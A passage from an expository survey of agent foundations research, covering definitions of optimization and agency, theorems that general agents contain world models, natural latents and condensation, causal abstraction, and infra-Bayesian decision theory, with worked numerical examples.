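Whether the bottle counts as an optimizing system depends on the description. If the configuration is the water's position within the bottle and the target is the water at the bottom, the water returns to the target after a shake, so the bottle qualifies for the same reason as the ball in the valley.

The requirement that the target set be small has a deeper problem, which also affects observation in Cartesian frames. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so a thousand states have a thousand successors, which can't fit into a set of ten. When the ball comes to rest, its energy passes into the ground and the air as heat, and the motion of the molecules still depends on where the ball started. The target set is small only if we count positions of the ball and ignore the molecules. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about a switch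 that someone forces to 1 whatever its earlier position. Forcing the switch has to release entropy somewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, and it counts as an improvement because people care about the switch and not about the photon. Flint wants every analysis to begin from the physical arrangement of the atoms, so that nobody forgets the engine, but his definition also needs a coarser description.

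*Defining optimization*, a reference page on the subject, notes that an observer could also look at any outcome and claim afterwards that the system was aiming for exactly that. The page says this isn't a serious threat, but that a good definition should explain what is wrong with it. Flint's definition does so for the billiard balls, since a nudge would have changed exactly where they came to rest. Yudkowsky answers the problem by penalizing complex goals. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, and someone claims that a mind wanted precisely that sequence. The outcome then has 30 bits of optimization power, but stating the goal takes about 30 bits, so positing a mind explains nothing.

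A commenter on Filan's post went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers who don't understand the mechanism. The commenter's example was bubbles in boiling water, which grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but which nobody pities because the physics is familiar. Filan disagreed, because he can understand an algorithm completely and reproduce it at will, and it still seems to him to be optimizing. I expect most programmers would side with him, though the exchange doesn't settle what the algorithm has that the bubbles lack.

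### From behaviour to structure

Flint deliberately defined optimization without reference to what goes on inside a system. Garrabrant had asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth revived the question in *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* (2022). According to *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, Wentworth offered a bounty for progress. Alex Altair led a small team working on the problem in early 2024 and described the result in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024).

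Altair uses "structure" to mean a model of the world, a way of planning with it, and a representation of what the agent values. He uses "behaviour" to mean good performance across a wide range of environments. The range has to be wide because simple tricks work in narrow ones. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops.

A giant look-up table is the obvious counterexample, since it can list the right action for every possible sequence of observations and contain no model or plan. But with only two possible observations per step, it needs over a million rows for sequences of 20. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description. He hopes for a theorem of the form

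$$\text{structure}(\pi)\ \ge\ f(\ell,t,\varepsilon)$$

for every policy $\pi$ that is at most $\ell$ bits long and comes within $\varepsilon$ of ideal performance by time $t$. Ideally $f$ would approach 1, the value for a perfect agent, as the run gets longer and the performance better, with $\ell$ kept as small as an agent's own description allows.

Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he has not defined structure or performance. He would be as happy with a disproof as with a proof. Commenters on Wentworth's version had suggested possible counterexamples, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough, though one could answer that a cough is a simple target or that evolution did the optimizing. Altair's setting is dualistic, and he left the embedded case for later.

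### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Their experimental test, mentioned in connection with boundaries, looks for systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change.

In one example, a mouse on ice chooses between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$ if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter can change how each variable depends on the others, and gives the mouse enough trials to adapt.

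1. Move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. The mouse now does better by going left, and its policy changes.
2. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It stops responding to changes in the cheese, so it had been adapting because of what its choice brings about. The choice is therefore a *decision*.
3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. Cheese is what it values for its own sake, its *utility*.

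Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers every decision and utility correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The proof also assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of later effects. The theorem therefore applies to systems that already consist of ideal agents and ordinary variables, and it doesn't derive agents from physics.

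Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where its history starts. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained program with frozen settings usually fails the test, while the training process passes.

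*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether the algorithm finds an agent also depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only if the diagram has separate variables for how things depend on each other, although the diagram without them describes essentially the same situation. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour.

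### Agents that must contain world models

One part of the structure Altair describes now has a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and sees the full state of a finite environment. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probability $P$ of each transition must not change over time. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone with access to the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability, with

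$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P=0.5$ and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and 0.075 if it can handle 101. For a rare transition with $P=0.01$, the bound with 101 sub-goals is 0.015, which is larger than the transition's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

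The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot will push it 100 times. Before starting, the robot must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. It switches when $k$ is near 70, so we can estimate the door's probability of opening from the switching point.

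The guarantee has to hold for long sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, however, a simplified version of their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing some goals completely.

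They contrast this with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that a controller must model what it controls. As they read it, the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller acts deterministically, and a controller that always does the same thing would satisfy it. Their result requires a fully observed environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction.

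The new theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but Richens and colleagues say that the agent might not use that information to plan, so the theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem. Altair's giant look-up table would also satisfy the theorem if it performed well enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the tree, because nobody can give a tree a list of goals and see which one it chooses.

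## Natural abstraction: world models at several levels

The theorem on general agents concerns policies detailed enough to reveal every transition probability of a small environment. An agent much smaller than its world can't store a model that complete. It needs high-level models, which describe objects like tables and chairs instead of particles.

Demski and Garrabrant pointed out in 2018 that standard probability theory does little to explain how world models at different levels fit together. An agent with limited processing power must use a crude model most of the time and decide when to switch to a finer one. If the two contradict each other, the conflict may be harmless, since the crude model is only an approximation, or it may mean that one of them needs revising.

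The problem is harder for an agent with goals, because a better model may not contain something the agent values. This is called an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the set of things that a model takes to exist. For instance, someone who wants to keep their body's vital force strong may learn that biology has no such force. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. This offers some protection, because a goal that doesn't mention particles can survive a revolution in particle physics. They had no account of what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

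### Information at a distance

John Wentworth's answer starts from the idea that, in everyday abstraction, a summary of one chunk of the world keeps the information that is relevant far away. The air in a room has an enormous number of molecules, but their exact positions soon stop mattering to anything outside, while the temperature continues to matter. Wentworth observes that such summaries are often much smaller than what they summarise, and that science could hardly work otherwise. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

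Two models can make identical predictions and have entirely different internal structures, a reason for doubting convergence that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had popularised. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reply that convergence seems common in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must pick out most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations, and engineers have had some success in merging them. This evidence is only suggestive, because human brains share a design and many networks learn from similar data, which could also explain the convergence.

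### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be observations of different parts of the world. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given $\Lambda$, so $P[X\mid\Lambda]=\prod_j P[X_j\mid\Lambda]$.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_j(X_j)$ for every $j$.

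Real cases are nearly always approximate. The approximate version allows errors of a few bits or fractions of a bit:

$$D_{KL}\Big(P[X,\Lambda]\,\Big\|\,P[\Lambda]\prod_j P[X_j\mid\Lambda]\Big)\le\varepsilon_{med},\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_j)\le\varepsilon_{red}\ \text{ for every } j$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only two parts, the left-hand quantity is their mutual information given $\Lambda$. $H(\Lambda\mid X_j)$ is the conditional entropy of $\Lambda$ given $X_j$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains once $X_j$ is known.

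The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far enough apart share almost no other information, because molecular chaos scrambles the details.

The errors are easy to calculate for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin's probability of landing heads, $\Lambda$, is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Someone flips it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon.

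1. For anyone who knows the bias, the morning's flips carry no information about the afternoon's. Mediation holds exactly.
2. A morning with $h$ heads and $t$ tails gives odds of $2^{h-t}$ to 1 in favour of the heads-heavy coin. A typical result for that coin, 67 heads and 33 tails, gives odds of about 17 billion to 1.
3. An even split would leave a full bit of uncertainty, but the chance of one is only about 1 in 4,500. Averaged over all results, the remaining uncertainty is 0.0012 bits. The afternoon is equally informative, so redundancy nearly holds.

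If each flip were a separate part, mediation would still hold, but one flip would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend dividing the data into large chunks. They treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, partly because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

If the bias can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite batch determines it exactly. Rounding the bias coarsely improves redundancy but worsens mediation, because the batches still share information about the digits that the rounding removed. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* uses a weaker condition, which requires each part to give approximately as much information about $\Lambda$ as all the parts together. With two long batches of equal length, each gives about half a bit less than both together.

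### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, with latent variables $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. It makes these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide some part of the world into the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probabilities to every combination of their values. They may disagree about everything else.
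- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so it fully explains the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if $\Lambda^A$ also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose $\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

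1. Fix any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
2. These two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary.
3. So $\Lambda^A$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda^B$, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's.

The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent. $X_1$ mediates trivially, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. These two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

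Bob's latent may contain information that Alice's lacks, but if both are natural, each is a function of the other. A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that mediates between the observables and the largest variable that each observable determines.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about a redundant variable given a mediating one is at most $\varepsilon_{med}+2\varepsilon_{red}$. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and considers every bias equally likely. The mediating variable is the bias, and the redundant one is the median of the first batch, which records whether most flips were heads. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about that median is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The uncertainty about the median given the bias is therefore at most about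 0.12 bits, and a more careful count of the errors halves this bound. The median isn't a natural latent, because by my calculation the two batches still share about 2.9 bits of information given the median. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof of the underlying result.

A participant in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* notes that the tolerance for error isn't guaranteed when the agents' predictions agree only approximately, although a version based on program lengths partly gets around this. The necessity half also depends on how unhelpfully Bob is allowed to organise his model. If he had to organise it sensibly, weaker conditions might be enough.

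More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible but informal reasons to expect that they do. A system that can pass along only a little information should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that must tolerate faulty inputs should favour a variable that every input reveals.

### Where natural latents fail

An exact natural latent exists between two observables only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Many pairs don't meet this requirement, including the sent and received bits in the noisy telephone example, where the line flips one bit in five. All four combinations of sent and received bit can occur, so only a constant can be computed from either bit alone. Using a constant as the latent leaves 0.27 bits of dependence unexplained.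 Using the sent bit removes all the dependence, but knowing the received bit still leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty about the sent bit.

Adding observations doesn't always help. In the earlier example of two fair coin tosses and a third bit recording whether they match, any two of the bits are independent, so again only a constant can be determined from each bit alone. No natural latent can therefore capture the dependence among all three.

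The theorem also assumes that the world has already been divided into observables. Wentworth and Lorell usually imagine these as regions separated in space or time, which is reasonable for a gas but less obviously so for a conversation or an economy. An embedded agent has to find the division itself, and the theorem does not cover two agents that divide the world differently.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, allows many latent variables, each attached to the observations it is about. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise how much text the clerk has to fetch. Material common to fluid mechanics and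 population dynamics, such as differential equations, then belongs in a shared notebook, because a visitor who asks about both would otherwise receive it twice.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three positions then holds one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The sequence contains four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares three ways of organizing these bits.

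| Where the topic is filed | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 | Bits fetched for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 | 6 |
| In one entry for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 4 | 5 |
| In one entry for all three words | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect for every question. The topic is also an exact natural latent, since each word reveals it and the words are otherwise independent. Condensation also includes the private choice of each word and, in larger examples, can include information shared by only some of the words. This suits world models with several levels better than a single latent does.

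Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements that are close enough to perfect must approximately correspond. For any set of observations, the variables attached to that set or to a larger one together contain nearly the same information in both arrangements, even if they divide it differently. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to speak of what agents have in common. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it also gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latents.

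Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the two coin tosses and their match are again a counterexample. Because any two of the three are independent, a perfect arrangement would have to file one bit under each, for a total of three, when two are enough. Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rules for tags and multiple questions are hard to justify except by their results. If visitors asked only one combined question at a time, the best arrangement would be to store a separate compressed answer to each.

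Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that still produce agreement. His *almost perfect condensation* requires, among other things, that an agent can recover a latent from the observations it concerns even if a limited number of those observations are missing. If the latents are also well separated, so that no two concern nearly the same observations, the latents in one arrangement should correspond one-to-one with those in another. He describes these results informally and says his definition has varied.

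The separation requirement is hard to meet in models with neighbouring levels. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for each branch. If a branch is a large part of the tree, it is hard to recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch, so the two levels are not well separated. He also considers a random walk that different agents summarise by recording its position at different times. The variables in their summaries don't match one to one, but each variable in one summary is nearly determined by a few variables in the other. That might be enough to translate between the summaries, though it is weaker than both agents having the same concepts.

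### A test on language models

Kirchner scored internal features of small neural networks by how efficiently they organise short texts, compared with storing each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Most of the data came in sets of 50,000 sequences. Kirchner extracted features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which looks for many directions in a network's activity, with only a few active at once, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variation. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and attached it to the token positions with which it shared mutual information.

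- **Artificial data.** Kirchner planted seven yes-or-no concepts in sequences of eight tokens, each true 15% of the time. The autoencoder achieved 86% of the improvement that the true concepts would give, and its best score came when each feature was active 15% of the time.
- **Openings of children's stories.** The autoencoder did better than PCA, and PCA better than random directions, both in a four-layer network and in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The autoencoder's top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".
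- **Repeated words.** GPT-2 small read five random words and then the first one again. The shared information was which of 50 words had come first. PCA won clearly, because its few features divided the words into broad groups while the autoencoder's each picked out a single word.
- **Random web text.** No method differed from separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits.

Kirchner attributes the last result to using token positions as the parts, since unrelated passages have little in common at, say, their fourth token. Grammatical units might work better. The experiment thus ran into the same difficulty as the theory, which doesn't specify what the parts are.

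The rankings suggest that the score measures something useful, but Kirchner stresses that they don't test the agreement theorem. Testing it would require checking whether two good representations, such as autoencoders trained from different random starting points, contain the same concepts attached to the same positions.

### Causal abstraction

Natural latents and condensation concern prediction, but an agent also needs to know what its actions would change. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on. Their common state is an exact natural latent, but an agent can't learn from it that flipping the switch changes the lamp or that removing the bulb doesn't move the switch.

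*Causal abstraction* makes such interventions the test of a high-level model. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give the standard definition, in which a map $\tau$ turns detailed states into high-level states and a map $\omega$ turns detailed interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model $\mathcal H$ abstracts the detailed model $\mathcal L$ if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

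$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal H^{\omega(i)}}=\tau\big(\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal L^{i}}\big)$$

Intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as intervening on the summary. Factored space models can also relate a variable to coarser versions of itself, but they derive the causal order from independence.

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) distinguish merging detailed states that have the same effects from merging those that respond to their causes in the same way. They adapt an example in which two advertisements may influence 100 voters. Voters who have the same probability of voting yes under every combination of advertisements can be grouped, but so can some voters whose probabilities differ. If an advertisement raises one voter's odds of voting yes from 1 to 2 and another's from 3 to 6, it doubles the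 odds for both. When exactly one of them votes yes, the chance that it was the first is one in four with or without the advertisement. A model of the advertisement's effect can therefore record only their combined number of yes votes.

Saulus and colleagues learn a high-level model from detailed data, whereas usually an expert proposes one and then tests it. They assume that many variables influence one another through a few hidden factors, and that each factor has some causes and some effects that it shares with no other factor. They test the method on simulated systems with known answers and examine what it finds in a network trained on arithmetic.

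Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether two levels are consistent, but it gives less reason to expect different minds to arrive at the same abstractions. A detailed system can have many valid abstractions, including an exact copy of itself, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them. The natural latent conditions are narrower and identify a particular variable when one exists. An agent that wants both reliable interventions and concepts it can share would need abstractions that satisfy both sets of conditions, since neither set implies the other.

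### The pointers problem

A person's goals refer to variables in that person's own model of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than directly to particles or sensor readings. A successor with a different model has to work out which of its own variables, if any, correspond to the ones the person cares about. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and it connects world models to robust delegation.

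If the valued variable is a natural latent, the theorem shows how a goal can carry over to a new theory. Someone who wanted a warm house before learning about atoms can keep the same goal afterwards. The new theory's variables determine the old temperature, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the house and explains the dependence between them. The theorem doesn't apply to the vital force, because biology doesn't share the old theory's predictions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, tries to avoid translating goals between theories by defining them over the computations that the universe runs.

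According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to find the part of an AI system that acts as its goal and replace it with the user's values, written in terms of abstractions the system already has. A participant in the *Natural Latents* discussion describes a related use. Suppose a person and an AI begin with the same predictions about some future observations, the person cares about a redundant variable, and the AI's latent mediates. The AI could then gather information, and the person could in principle read off the variable from the AI's latent without seeing the observations.

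The same participant points out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, even approximately. One example may be whether a friend's affection is sincere, which might not be clear from a record of either what the friend said or what the friend did. Such a variable fails the redundancy condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a successor's model contains it.

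## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when the true world fits no hypothesis

Natural latents and condensation describe what a small model of a large world should contain, but both assume that the agent can assign a probability to everything in the model. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, drops this assumption. A hypothesis may describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

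Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, came up with most of the ideas, and Alexander Appel developed them with her. They presented the theory in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa.

They argue that a learning algorithm can only use hypotheses that take less computing power than the algorithm itself, so realizability fails in any world that contains the algorithm. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that two agents usually can't each have an exact model of the other. Reflective oracles sometimes make this possible, but she considers them fragile because the agents must settle on the same kind of oracle in advance.

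Kosoy objects that Bayesian agents are dogmatic. All their hypotheses are computationally simple, so they give probability one to the false claim that the world is simple, and no evidence can change this. She and Appel look for guarantees that require only some *properties* of the world to be simple.

### Credal sets and a small bet

A *credal set* is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means the set includes its edges. A set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. A larger set expresses *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. Economists and statisticians already used such sets, and Kosoy and Appel connected them to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring.

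If $\Psi$ is a credal set and $U$ is the agent's utility, the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set:

$$V(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value, a rule called *maximin*. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case "Murphy".

In Kosoy's simplest example, the probability of some event lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and the agent may buy or sell one for 40 cents.

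| Choice | Average gain if the probability is 0.3 | Average gain if it is 0.45 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −10 cents | +5 cents | −10 cents |
| Sell | +10 cents | −5 cents | −5 cents |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does neither. It would buy below 30 cents and sell above 45 cents, whereas a Bayesian would switch from buying to selling at a single price.

A second ticket costs 58 cents and pays $1 if the event does *not* happen. Its chance of paying is at least 0.55, so in the worst case it loses 3 cents on average. But the two tickets together cost 98 cents and always pay $1. The agent refuses each ticket alone but accepts the pair, because the two worst cases can't both occur. A maximin agent may therefore choose an action because it offsets possible losses from another.

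### A rule for every other bit

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives probability one to the even-numbered bits being 0. It puts no constraint on the odd-numbered bits.

Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that any average is a single distribution, so it also gives definite predictions about the odd bits, and these may be wrong.

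Such errors can lead an agent to bet badly. Suppose the agent can bet $1 at even odds on each of the first 100 bits, and the odd-numbered bits come from a rival that runs the agent's predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. A Bayesian that always bets on the likelier bit loses all 50 odd-numbered bets, so it can at best break even overall. An agent that plans for the worst case in the credal set bets only on the even-numbered bits and wins $50.

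An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many such hypotheses $\Psi_1,\Psi_2,\dots$, with ordinary prior weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

One hypothesis might concern the even bits, another the odd bits, and a third the relation between neighbouring bits. Kosoy says that if the true world belongs to one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it.

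### Updating without forgetting the other branch

An agent that learns from an observation in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, may then want to abandon its own plan. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after making an observation, it still prefers what it had planned to do in that case.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

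- In COPY, it earns 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the policy of always saying "tails" averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Matching the coin averages 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees only 0.25. Always saying "tails" is the best policy that doesn't randomise.

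Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments made this equally likely, so Bayes' rule doesn't favour either. Each word now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent sees no reason to prefer "tails". It has forgotten that on the other branch, where it would have said "tails", COPY would have paid more than REVERSE HEADS. That branch contributed $0.5\times1=0.5$ to the plan's value in COPY and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back restores the original preference:

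| Word after seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair $(m,b)$. The *measure* $m$ resembles a probability distribution, but its total may be less than one. The number $b$ records the utility from branches that did not occur. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair changes as follows:

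$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \Big(m|_L,\ \ b+\sum_{h\notin L}m(h)\,U(h)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is a possible history, and $m|_L$ is $m$ restricted to the histories in which $L$ happens. A final step shifts and rescales all the values together, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If there is only one pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

To stay consistent when it updates, the agent must know its utility function and what it would have done on the other branch, so its beliefs now depend on what it wants. Updating this way lets it follow the policy that looked best at the start, as updateless decision theory recommends, and still revise its beliefs as it goes.

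The 2020 theory leaves out randomised policies, partly because of embeddedness. Such a policy assumes a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or influence. Kosoy and Appel prefer to treat any random-number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased, insecure or missing.

### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe how the environment responds to actions, so they cannot directly express that a predictor has foreseen the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel give the agent Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, which lets Murphy choose any prediction. If the agent's action ever contradicts the prediction, the agent enters a state of infinite reward called *Nirvana*.

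In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs become:

| Choice | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the Nirvana rule, a false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be right and takes one box. Without the rule, taking one box would guarantee nothing and taking both would guarantee $1,000, so a maximin agent would take both. The agent's experience can never refute the rule, because a perfect predictor never makes the mistake that would trigger it.

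Nirvana began as an ad hoc device. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. An empty set represents a contradiction, and the minimum over it is infinite by convention. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives Nirvana infinite reward, which covers every problem of this kind but complicates the mathematics. The alternative, a reward of 1 at every later step, is more elegant but covers fewer problems.

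The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees the box is full. Even if that is the agent's policy, Murphy can choose the false prediction that the agent would take both boxes, which leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so the prediction is never tested and the agent never reaches Nirvana. It gets $1,000, which it could also have guaranteed by always taking both boxes.

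Kosoy and Appel call a problem *pseudocausal* if outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. Their method handles pseudocausal problems, including counterfactual mugging, where the agent really is asked for money half the time. Kosoy told Filan that pseudocausality might be an acceptable standard for a fair problem, though she wasn't sure. One can also add noise. If the large box is full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, a false prediction has a 1% chance of being exposed, and 1% of an infinite reward is still infinite. Kosoy finds this repair "a little hacky".

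The agent in this theory still has fixed channels for its actions and observations. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is designed to remove them, and it uses a "bridge transform" to derive which computations are running if a given physical hypothesis is true.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows that such an agent can learn. In its setting, the agent repeatedly takes an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

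They measure regret against the reward that the true model guarantees. Let $\theta$ range over all the ways nature could behave that are consistent with $M$:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\cdot\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big)$$

If the best guarantee is 0.7 a round, a learner that earns 680 over 1,000 rounds against the least favourable behaviour has a regret of 20, even if someone with perfect foresight could have earned 900. This standard is lower than the usual one, which compares the learner with the best action in hindsight. But for some problems of this kind, any learner's regret by the usual standard grows exponentially with episode length.

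The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The learner knows how actions and outcomes determine rewards.
- At least one model in its class is true, meaning that nature never leaves that model's credal sets.
- The class is simple enough to learn, for example because it is finite or has few dimensions.

The algorithm makes its predictions with a kind of prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each model becomes a bettor that bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the model. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. If the market kept making predictions that conflicted with a true model, that model's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 models and a 1% tolerance for failure, the total squared error is at most $\ln(200{,}000)\approx12.2$, no matter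 how long the algorithm runs. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits if the market keeps overestimating rewards.

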